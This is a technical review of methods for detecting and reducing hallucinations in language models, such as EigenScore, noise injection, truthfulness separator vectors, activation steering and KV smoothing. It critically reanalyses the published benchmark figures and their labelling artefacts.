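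Generating several answers is harder on a small device. At the 32 milliseconds per token that Liu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.2-3B, a 50-token answer takes 1.6 seconds, and ten answers generated one after another take 16 seconds. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but uses more memory. Llama-3.1-8B stores about 0.13 MB of attention data per token at 16-bit precision, so ten answers of 500 tokens need roughly 650 MB on top of the memory for the model.

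The extra answers may also add little. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and four tasks, and found none reliable across all of them. The probability of a single answer was a strong baseline. One of the best scores combined that probability with disagreement between sampled answers, but it ranked answers much as the probability alone did (rank correlation of at least 0.78).

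Sampling makes more sense when the software needs several answers anyway. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies EigenScore to programming problems, where a system may write several candidate programs and choose among them. In that case, the only extra computation is comparing the programs.

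## Altering internal features to improve detection

The detectors described so far use a model's hidden states as they are. Other methods first change the hidden states, or the scores computed from them, to make errors easier to detect. A change made while the model is generating text can also alter the answer the user receives, but a change made after the last token affects only the detector.

### Clipping extreme values

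EigenScore misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen, Liu and colleagues try to make such errors less uniform by limiting extreme values in the second-to-last layer, which they believe make the model overconfident. Clipping replaces each value $h$ with

$$\text{FC}(h) = \min\big(h_{\max},\ \max(h_{\min},\ h)\big)$$

Clipping the vector (0.5, 12, −0.8) to limits of −3 and 3 gives (0.5, 3, −0.8). In practice, each coordinate has its own limits. The software keeps the values from 3,000 tokens in a memory bank and sets the limits to clip the top and bottom 0.2% of each coordinate's values, or about six at each end.

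Clipping changes the text of the samples as the model generates them. This is the only way it can affect EigenScore, which uses the middle layer, because a change near the top of the network reaches that layer only through the next token the model generates. An application could show the user an answer generated without clipping and use the clipped runs only for checking.

The table gives AUROC without and with clipping. Length-normalised entropy is a score based on the token probabilities of the sampled answers.

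| Detector | LLaMA-7B, CoQA | LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | OPT-6.7B, CoQA | OPT-6.7B, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EigenScore | 0.793 → 0.804 | 0.759 → 0.765 | 0.753 → 0.765 | 0.771 → 0.779 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 → 0.766 | 0.738 → 0.748 | 0.712 → 0.726 | 0.715 → 0.724 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 → 0.700 | 0.728 → 0.734 | 0.614 → 0.626 | 0.740 → 0.748 |

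Clipping improved all 12 scores, by about 1 point on average, but the gain depends on how the limits are set. When Chen, Liu and colleagues computed the limits from the current input alone, EigenScore on LLaMA-7B fell to 0.781 on CoQA and 0.748 on Natural Questions, both lower than without clipping. With limits computed in advance from a batch of inputs, it scored higher than without clipping on CoQA (0.799) but still lower on Natural Questions (0.753).

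In two of the paper's examples, clipping also led the detector to flag answers that were at least partly correct. When asked for the top five wine-producing states, LLaMA-7B answered "California" ten times. With clipping, the answers also included Washington, New York and Michigan, and EigenScore rose from −2.42 to −1.32, above the cutoff of −1.74. When asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model answered "Edward Kenway" ten times, and clipping again produced enough other names for the detector to flag the answer. The paper counts both as hallucinations caught. The reference answers were "Washington" and "third-person perspective", but California is a leading wine state and Edward Kenway is the game's main character.

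The remaining example is a real error, in which the model named Freddie Mercury instead of Clare Torry as the singer of "The Great Gig in the Sky". Clipping changed only one of the ten answers, and the detector still missed the error. Clipping can make a model less consistent about things it gets right. The small gains in AUROC suggest that clipping increases the variation in wrong answers only slightly more than in right ones.

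### Adding noise inside the model

Ordinary sampling draws different tokens from the same probabilities. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99, nearly every sample will contain it. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, perturb the layers inside the model so that the probabilities themselves differ from one answer to the next. Their method has four steps:

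1. Draw a random vector whose coordinates lie between 0 and a small limit $\alpha$, such as 0.05.
2. Add this vector to the output of the small network inside each of the upper layers, roughly the top third, at every token of one answer.
3. Sample the answer at temperature 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random vectors until there are ten answers, then compute the entropy of the final answers, as in semantic entropy but grouping only identical answers.

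Because the vector stays the same throughout an answer, each run behaves like a slightly different model. The idea is that an answer the model has learned well should persist despite these small changes.

The table shows AUROC without and with noise. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
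| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.781 → 0.813 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.776 → 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain was 4.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise has more effect when the model reasons over several steps, because the uncertainty accumulates. The two models below 4 billion parameters gained most on GSM8K, but Gemma-2B's score there was only slightly better than guessing even with noise.

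Sampling tokens more randomly improves detection less than adding noise does. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 without noise increased AUROC only from 0.716 to 0.723, whereas AUROC was 0.790 with noise at a temperature of 0.8. Liu and colleagues also tested noise alone, always choosing the most likely token. The resulting entropies had a correlation of 0.58 with those from ordinary sampling, so the two kinds of variation only partly overlap.

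The labels may exaggerate the gain. In the GSM8K case study, a question counts as hallucinated if most of its ten answers are wrong. If no answer appears at least five times, most of the ten must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. The label therefore depends partly on entropy itself, and noise that merely scattered the answers could raise AUROC. However, majority-vote accuracy hardly changed (23.6% without noise and 24.1% with it), so the noise did not turn many right answers into wrong ones.

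On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than adding noise. For Llama-2-7B, predictive entropy, which uses token probabilities, reached 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it. Answer entropy reached only 0.751 with noise.

As with clipping, the noise changes the sampled answers, but the user can receive one generated without it. Adding the noise does not noticeably slow sampling.

### Reshaping the space around a finished answer

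*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), which is meant to move truthful and hallucinated answers into separate clusters. After the model has written its answer, it processes the question and answer again with the TSV added to its hidden states. This steering changes how the model represents the answer but leaves the text unchanged. Removing the vector restores the original model.

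The method adds the vector $v$ to the hidden state of every token at one early or middle layer:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \lambda v$$

with a strength $\lambda$ of 5. This moves every answer by the same amount, so at that layer the distances between answers do not change. They change later because the following layers are not linear. Suppose a later step replaces negative numbers with zero. Two answers with values of −2 and −1 both become 0 and look identical. If the vector first adds 2, the values become 0 and 1, and the step leaves them apart.

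The detector takes the last token's hidden state at the final layer, scales it to length 1 and calls the result $r$. It compares $r$ with two reference directions, or prototypes, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{hall}}$:

$$p(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot r}}{e^{\kappa\,\mu_{\text{true}}\cdot r} + e^{\kappa\,\mu_{\text{hall}}\cdot r}}$$

where $c$ is the class and $\kappa = 10$. If the cosine similarity is 0.6 with the truthful prototype and 0.4 with the hallucinated one, the answer's probability of being truthful is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$.

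**Stage one** uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each other dataset. Training adjusts $v$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(c \mid r)$ for the correct class. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. After each update, the prototypes move slightly towards the current class averages $\bar r_c$:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\big(0.99\,\mu_c + 0.01\,\bar r_c\big)$$

**Stage two** adds unlabelled answers. The current detector could simply label each one by itself, but it might then put nearly all of them in one class. Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, prevents this by fixing the share of each class. If there are $M$ unlabelled answers and $P_{mc}$ is the detector's probability that answer $m$ belongs to class $c$, divided by $M$, the method finds the assignment $Q$ that minimises

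$$-\sum_{m,c} Q_{mc}\log P_{mc} - \epsilon H(Q), \qquad \sum_c Q_{mc} = \frac{1}{M}, \quad \sum_m Q_{mc} = w_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of labelled answers in class $c$. The entropy term $H(Q)$, weighted by $\epsilon = 0.05$, makes the problem quick to solve by repeated rescaling.

Suppose the detector gives four unlabelled answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of being hallucinated, and half the labelled answers are hallucinated. If each answer were labelled separately, all four would be labelled hallucinated. Optimal transport matches the split in the labelled answers, so it labels the first two hallucinated and the other two truthful. The last two labels are doubtful because they contradict the detector's probabilities. A filter keeps only the 128 answers whose assigned labels agree best with those probabilities and adds them to the training set, and training continues. The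 assigned labels were right for 95% of the selected answers on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA.

| Model and detector | Labelled training answers | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B: HaloScope | none | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: SAPLMA | all | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: TSV | 32 or 64 | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
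| Llama-3.1-8B: TSV | all | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: HaloScope | none | 0.813 | 0.734 | 0.766 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: SAPLMA | all | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: TSV | 32 or 64 | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: TSV | all | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.762 |

With 32 or 64 labelled answers, TSV beat a fully supervised SAPLMA probe in seven of the eight comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, stage one alone scored 0.809 on TruthfulQA, and stage two added 3 to 5 points across the four datasets. Performance dropped with only 8 labelled answers. Park and colleagues used another 100 question-answer pairs to choose the layer and other settings, so the total number of labels is higher than 32 or 64.

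TSV's scores on TruthfulQA varied across other models: 0.809 with Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.836 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.766 with Llama-3.1-70B. A vector trained on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, about 4 points below one trained on TriviaQA.

The main labels came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, TSV's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 for Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. TSV still beat SAPLMA in all four comparisons that used GPT-4o's labels.

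It is less clear that the vector itself causes the improvement. In a test without it, where only the prototypes were trained, AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, and Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the space is essential. But the prototypes start as random directions, and each update keeps about 99% of the weight on their previous values. The published settings give stage one 20 updates, so about 82% of the weight is still on the random start when it ends. A detector built on nearly random directions would do badly however much useful information the hidden states contained, and SAPLMA's results show that they contain a good deal.

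The paper does not compare TSV with an ordinary probe trained on the same 32 answers, which would be a fairer comparison. It does test LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights, using the same two stages. LoRA scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, almost as high as TSV, but it trained 3.4 million parameters, compared with about 4,000 for TSV.

### Smoothing the scores of neighbouring tokens

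In a long answer, a detector should show which words are wrong. Scores for single tokens are noisy, but false passages usually span several tokens, so *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) corrects each token's score based on its neighbours.

CORTEX is designed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. A separate open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters reads the finished answer twice, with and without the documents. For each token $i$, the detector takes the difference between the two final-layer hidden states:

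$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The documents should affect a token more if they support it. But a later token may depend on a supported fact that the answer has already stated, in which case the direct effect is weak. CORTEX therefore computes a second feature, which subtracts the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by how much attention $\alpha_{ij}$ token $i$ pays to each one:

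$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A small classifier turns the two features into a raw score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The open model takes only the text as input, so it can check answers written by a closed commercial model.

The smoothing step treats the labels as a chain. Let $z_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is hallucinated and 0 if not. The probability of a whole sequence of labels is

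$$P(z \mid s) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(z_i)\prod_i \rho(z_i, z_{i+1})$$

where $\phi_i(1) = s_i$ and $\phi_i(0) = 1 - s_i$. The factor $\rho$ equals $p_{\text{stay}}$ if two neighbouring labels are the same and $1 - p_{\text{stay}}$ if they differ. The smoothed score of a token is the total probability of all sequences in which that token is hallucinated.

Take three tokens with raw scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and let $p_{\text{stay}}$ be 0.9. The sequence with no hallucinated token has the weight

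$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.0656$$

The first three factors come from the scores and the last two from the unchanged labels. If only the middle token is hallucinated, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0073. The weights of the four sequences with a hallucinated middle token add up to 0.0292, and those of all eight sequences add up to 0.0964. The middle token's smoothed score is therefore 0.0292/0.0964 = 0.30, while its neighbours' scores rise to 0.16. A cutoff of 0.5 no longer flags the middle token.

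Smoothing helps if the spike was noise. But if the three tokens are "on Tuesday morning" and the document gives Thursday, the raw scores may be identical, and smoothing then removes a correct warning about a one-word error. The risk is greater in a long answer. Furumai and colleagues set $p_{\text{stay}}$ to 0.993 for scoring tokens, which corresponds to runs of about 143 tokens with the same label. At that setting, a single score of 0.9 between long stretches of 0.1 would fall below 0.001. It would still be higher than its neighbours' scores, but any long passage of moderately suspicious tokens could outrank it.

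The table shows how smoothing affected three detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages. RAGLens detects hallucinations using sparse features. Scores are average precision, which summarises precision across all recall levels and is more informative than AUROC when few tokens are hallucinated.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
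| SAPLMA | 0.389 → 0.491 | 0.418 → 0.508 | 0.403 → 0.497 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 → 0.519 | 0.458 → 0.507 | 0.424 → 0.526 |
| CORTEX | 0.518 → 0.569 | 0.534 → 0.594 | 0.486 → 0.547 |

Smoothing helped all three detectors, and SAPLMA gained more than CORTEX. The paper's main comparison is between smoothed CORTEX and unsmoothed alternatives, and there CORTEX leads RAGLens by 12 to 14 points. When both are smoothed, the lead is 2 to 9 points. On a second dataset, HalluRAG, smoothed RAGLens outperformed CORTEX with Qwen and Mistral.

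HalluRAG's labels also favour smoothing because they cover whole sentences. If one word in a sentence is wrong, every token in that sentence counts as hallucinated, so spreading a high score to neighbouring tokens improves the result. Even on RAGTruth, Furumai and colleagues found an answer in which smoothing merged several errors into one long passage that included correct text.

Smoothing scores affects only the warnings a user sees. Lowering the score for "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, could remove a warning but would not change the word. Averaging the hidden state at "Tuesday" with its neighbours during generation, however, would alter the input to later layers and could change the next word. Key-value smoothing, covered in the next section, also intervenes in the model's computation.

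### Removing reasoning steps before detection

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 66 steps and about 2,300 tokens per question on TruthfulQA, and 254 steps on CodeElo, a set of programming problems. Much of this text adds little. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh et al., 2026) classified the model's steps on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, as 27% informative, 24% irrelevant and 49% repetitive.

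Their method, REDE, removes unhelpful steps before a detector examines the reasoning. The final answer stays as it was. REDE needs no human labels for training. It first measures how much attention the last token of the answer pays to each step. The steps with the most attention serve as examples of informative steps, and those with the least as examples of noise. A small network then learns to map each step to a vector $z$, minimising

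$$\operatorname{mean}_{T}(1-\text{sim}) + \lambda_1 \operatorname{mean}_{B}(\text{sim}) + \lambda_2 \operatorname{mean}_{T,B}(\text{sim})$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two steps, $T$ is the group with the most attention and $B$ the group with the least. The first term pulls informative steps together. The second scatters the noisy steps, and the third pushes the two groups apart.

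For a new answer, REDE measures the distance from each step to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the same chain and drops the 70% of steps with the largest distances. It then passes the remaining steps to the detector, along with the question and answer.

The table gives AUROC for a supervised probe before and after filtering. MATH here combines three sets of mathematics problems, and MultihopQA contains questions that require several facts.

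| Model | TruthfulQA | MATH | CodeElo | MultihopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.804 → 0.864 | 0.811 → 0.871 | 0.828 → 0.872 | 0.778 → 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.700 → 0.744 | 0.772 → 0.839 | 0.751 → 0.826 | 0.701 → 0.787 |

In one example, Qwen3-8B made an arithmetic mistake in an 84-step solution. Filtering the solution raised the probe's hallucination score from 0.41 to 0.86. In another example, filtering lowered the score of a correct but wordy solution from 0.77 to 0.28.

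The choice of steps matters, since dropping steps at random lowered the probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.804 to 0.746. A simpler rule, keeping the steps with the most attention, gave 0.850 without training a network. One of four existing methods for shortening a model's reasoning gave 0.873, slightly more than REDE's 0.864. REDE agreed with human labels on 86% of the AIME steps, but labeling every step as noise would have agreed on 73%. The test sets are small, with about 200 questions for TruthfulQA and 100 for CodeElo, so differences of a point or two mean little.

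Fang and colleagues also tested older detectors on these reasoning models. On TruthfulQA, TSV scored 0.699 with Qwen3-8B and 0.526 with the DeepSeek model. In its original tests, on models that answer directly, it scored 0.842 and 0.873. EigenScore scored 0.495 and 0.453 on the same questions, at or below chance. The two sets of TSV results are not exactly comparable, because Fang and colleagues trained TSV on hidden states from the layer that suited their method, while Park and colleagues chose the layer separately for each dataset.

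## Altering or smoothing hidden states to change the answer

The Truthfulness Separator Vector alters hidden states only after the model has finished writing. Other methods make similar changes during writing to improve the answer. Editing one token's hidden state affects the layers above it, and so the choice of the next token. The edit can also affect later tokens, because each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token. Attention compares each new token with the stored keys to set how much of each stored value to mix in. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works, that an edit persists only if it changes a key or value that later steps read.

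### Adding a vector

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a gap in LLaMA-7B. Probes on its internal activations could tell true answers to TruthfulQA from false ones with an accuracy about 40 points higher than the model's own accuracy in answering. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), tries to narrow that gap in three steps:

1. Train a probe on the output of every attention head (each layer runs several heads in parallel) and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
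2. For each of those heads, find the direction $\theta$ from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations along it.
3. At every token the model writes, shift the head's output $a$:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The best strength $\alpha$ was 15, so the method shifts each chosen head by 15 standard deviations. Because the shift is the same for every token, the software can fold it into the model's parameters in advance, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

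AdaSteer varies the strength with the input. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, add two vectors:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c$$

AdaSteer defends against requests that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. It uses two vectors, one that pushes the model towards refusing and one that pushes it towards complying. The strength of each vector is a linear function of the input's position along the corresponding direction. Neither vector comes from examples of true and false answers.

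SADI (Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention), by Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, has no fixed vector at all. It amplifies selected parts of the input's own activations:

$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the elements that differ most between right and wrong answers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. With $\delta = 0.5$, selected values of 2 and −2 become 3 and −3. Adding a fixed 1 would instead give 3 and −1.

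*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps ITI's additive shift but chooses its direction for each input. For every selected head, it clusters the activations for true and false answers separately, then pairs the clusters. Each pair gives one direction, and the method uses the one that best fits the current activation. On six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this raised the combined TruthfulQA score described below by an average of 9.9% over the best method with a single fixed operation.

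### Truthful answers and empty ones

On TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a method can raise the truthfulness rate just by making the model refuse to answer. Researchers therefore also measure the share of informative answers, and usually report the product of the two rates. The informativeness figures for Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA-7B, are calculated from the other two columns.

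| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, unmodified | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unmodified | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| with CAA | 71.6% | 83.8% | 60.0% |
| with SADI on attention heads | 77.7% | 98.5% | 76.6% |
| with SADI on hidden states | 35.1% | 51.7% | 25.4% |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one fixed vector to the hidden states. It made Llama-2-7B-chat more truthful, but so many answers became uninformative that the product of truthfulness and informativeness fell.

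The product is an imperfect safeguard because it can rise without any additional good answers. Suppose a model gives 50 good answers and 50 false but informative ones. Its truthfulness is 50%, its informativeness is 100% and the product is 50%. If it then refuses 25 of the questions it used to get wrong, both rates become 75% and the product rises to 56%.

ITI's gain on Vicuna is too large to be explained this way. If 88.6% of the answers are truthful and about 84% are informative, at least 72% are both, whereas at most 55.6% were both before. By the same reasoning, SADI on attention heads has a real gain of at least 9 points. However, ITI made Vicuna worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average error (cross-entropy) from 2.63 to 3.36. On the original LLaMA-7B, with 5% of the questions available as examples, ITI's product of the truthful and informative rates was 43.5%, while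 putting solved examples in the prompt gave 49.5%. Combining both methods gave 51.4%.

A combined score can also rise while truthfulness falls. Huang cites the results of DoLa, a method that compares predictions from early and late layers, on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1% because informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Truthfulness alone fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

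Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage entirely. When SADI altered hidden states instead of attention heads, the share of questions on which Llama-2-7B-chat ranked the true option first doubled from 33% to 67%. Its written answers collapsed, as the last row of the table shows. (The two rates in that row multiply to 18.2%, not the published 25.4%, but either figure is far below the unmodified model's.)

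Strong steering can make a model's output incoherent. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), sample outputs were coherent without steering, but at high strengths they often repeated one token or short string dozens of times. The paper scored each output by its similarity to reference answers and warns that this score means little when the output is gibberish.

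Steering can avoid making answers less informative, at least on this benchmark. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that adjusting the steering by feedback raised the product for Llama-3-8B by about 17% while more than 96% of the answers remained informative. A simpler method, ActAdd, raised it by 13% but made the answers less informative.

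### Removing a subspace

A projection removes part of a hidden state without adding anything. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) applies this method to Whisper, a speech recognition model that sometimes invents words when a recording contains only noise. For example, it transcribed the sound of a jackhammer as "thank you".

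They collect hidden states from noise recordings that produced invented text and from others that correctly produced none. They subtract one group from the other, example by example, and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which the groups differ most. These directions form the rows of a matrix $B$, and the method replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

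For a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and a hidden state (2, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the method subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along that direction. The method doesn't change a hidden state that already has no such component, whereas adding a vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount.

The gated version first runs Whisper normally, and Whisper estimates the probability that the recording contains no speech. The gated version runs Whisper again with the projection only if that probability exceeds a low threshold (0.05 for the largest model).

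| Whisper model | Setting | Noise clips with invented text | Word error rate on clear speech | Clear speech rejected as noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | unmodified | 23.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | always on | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| | gated | 1.5% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Medium | unmodified | 26.5% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| | always on | 1.8% | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| | gated | 2.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Large-v3 | unmodified | 44.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
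| | always on | 1.5% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| | gated | 8.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |

Gating removed most of the harm to real speech on the large model but only a modest part on the medium one. The gated medium model still rejected 10% of harder speech recordings.

The projection makes the system abstain more often by raising Whisper's estimate that a recording contains no speech, so that an existing filter discards the text. An empty transcript is correct for noise, but a user who asks a question usually wants an answer. On the large model, a separate speech detector did nearly as well as the gated projection. It left invented text in 5.2% of noise clips, averaged over three datasets, compared with 4.1% for the gated projection, and it rejected no real speech.

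### Smoothing keys and values over tokens

KVSmooth makes each token's stored key and value more like those of the token before. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KVSmooth*, designed it for models that describe images. They found that as a description gets longer, the scores of objects that are really in the picture decline and those of invented objects rise. Smoothing is meant to slow this drift. At token $t$ in each treated layer,

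$$\hat K_t = (1-\lambda_t)K_t + \lambda_t K_{t-1}, \qquad \hat V_t = (1-\lambda_t)V_t + \lambda_t V_{t-1}$$

If a coordinate's previous value is 1, its new value is 5 and $\lambda_t$ is 0.8, the model stores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

The strength depends on how widely the token spreads its attention, measured by the entropy of its attention weights. Jiang and colleagues observed that tokens with widely spread attention tend to precede invented objects. KVSmooth sets $\lambda_t$ to the share of the latest 15 entropy values that are lower than the current token's. A token with higher entropy than 12 of the 15 gets $\lambda_t$ = 12/15 = 0.8. The method then limits $\lambda_t$ to within 0.2 of a reference value, which was 0.9, 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.

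On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share of captions that mention an absent object fell from 41.8% to 18.2%. The F1 score for naming objects, which penalises both invented and missing objects, rose slightly from 77.5 to 79.2, so the improvement did not come merely from naming fewer objects. Two other 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. The results depend heavily on what the method smooths. When Jiang and colleagues smoothed the output of attention directly, LLaVA's F1 fell to 74.7, and the share of InstructBLIP captions with invented objects rose to 84.4%, from 61.4% without smoothing.

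There seems to be no published test of this technique on a small text-only model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method, DeLask, which blends the hidden states of deep layers with those of the layers before them. It therefore smooths across layers rather than across tokens. The technique's success with images may not carry over to text. A long caption can drift away from an unchanging picture, whereas a false answer to a factual question often depends on one name or date. Blending the stored vectors for that name with those of the previous word could blur the information needed to predict later tokens.

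### Correcting only when the detector fires

All of these edits can spoil an answer that was right. Gating tries to prevent this by intervening only when a detector's score passes a threshold. Nielsen and colleagues use PCNET's density score $S$ for this purpose. At each token, they convert it into a strength between 0 and 1:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-\tau)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. If $\beta$ is below 0.05, the model continues as normal. That corresponds to a score about 2.9 below the threshold, so weak corrections begin well before the detector would flag a hallucination.

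Their own correction method, PC-LDCD (Probabilistic Circuit Latent Density Contrastive Decoding), does not edit hidden states. It takes the eight most likely next tokens, estimates the hidden state that each would lead to, and picks the token $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(c) - \beta\, S(h_c)$$

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to a state with an anomaly score of 7, while token B has a probability of 0.3 and leads to a state with a score of 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, A gets −0.51 − 3.5 = −4.01 and B gets −1.20 − 1.0 = −2.20, so the method chooses B. At $\beta = 0.05$, A gets −0.86 and B gets −1.30, so it chooses A. The hidden states influence the choice of token, but the model still computes every state in the ordinary way. The method needs up to eight extra passes through the last layer for each flagged token.

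Nielsen and colleagues compared PC-LDCD with five other methods, including ITI, AdaSteer, SADI and ICD, on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. ICD contrasts the model's predictions with deliberately induced hallucinations. Corruption is the share of originally correct answers that a method makes wrong when it runs without the gate. Preservation is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct with the gate. The other columns give the share of answers that exactly match a reference, without and with the gate.

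| Method | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Corruption, ungated | Preservation, gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITI | 0.13 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.50 | 63.5% | 76.9% |
| DoLa | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 55.3% | 77.8% |
| AdaSteer | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.55 → 0.75 | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| SADI | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 53.7% | 78.6% |
| ICD | 0.66 → 0.81 | 0.45 → 0.70 | 57.0% | 77.2% |
| PC-LDCD | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.49 → 0.72 | 53.7% | 79.3% |
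| Average | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 56.5% | 78.0% |

On these figures, correction without a gate damages more than half of the correct answers, and gating reduces this to about 22%. The paper's abstract describes PC-LDCD as "reducing the mean corruption rate to 53.7%", but that is its rate without the gate, and SADI has the same ungated rate. With the gate, PC-LDCD still fails to preserve about 21% of correct answers. Its preservation rate is 0.7 points higher than SADI's, while both rates vary by about 24 points across models and runs.

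### Why every unmodified model scores 0.50

In the same experiment, the unmodified score on SQuAD and TriviaQA is exactly 0.50 for all four models, including one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, because the test set deliberately contains 150 correct and 150 hallucinated answers for each dataset.

Those answers seem to come from the dataset instead of the model, as the mismatched examples described earlier suggest. When the method "corrects" the name of Henry VIII's second wife from "PARIS" to "Anne Boleyn", the model may just be answering the question for the first time.

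This matters for the gains from gating. Suppose the gate is perfect. It leaves the 150 correct answers alone, and the correction method answers the other 150 questions. If that method gets a share $a$ right when it answers everything, the gated score will be

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{a}{2}$$

For PC-LDCD on TriviaQA, $a$ is 0.49, so the formula gives 0.745, and the published score is 0.72. For ITI, which gets almost nothing right, the formula gives 0.51 and the published score is 0.50. All 12 gated scores in the table are within 0.05 of this prediction. The rise from 0.43 to 0.69 is therefore roughly what any method with that accuracy would show if a good detector returned the supplied correct answers untouched. It provides little evidence about whether gating protects answers that a small model wrote itself. The main results also lack the most informative control, in which the gate fires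 and the unmodified model answers the question.

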